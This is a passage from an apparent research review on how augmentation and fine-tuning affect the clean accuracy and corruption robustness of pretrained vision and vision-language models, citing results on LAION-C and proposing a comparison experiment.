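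The earlier results on pretrained or recent networks are mixed. Siedel and colleagues' synthetic images did not lower a pretrained vision transformer's clean accuracy compared with simpler augmentation, but S&D lowered ConvNeXt-base's clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning can instead trade robustness for clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite work in which it raised the clean accuracy of pretrained models but reduced their effective robustness. For these models, the practical problem may be keeping the robustness gained in pretraining while adapting them to a task, which weight-averaging methods such as WiSE-FT are designed to do.

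Even less is known about the clean cost for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Li and colleagues tested two from 2024 on part of LAION-C. GPT-4o reached 54.1% accuracy and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, close to the best human participants' 55.2%. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune either model or report its clean accuracy. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of such a model for equally long, one on clean images and one on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, and then compare them on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on distortions that neither copy had trained on.
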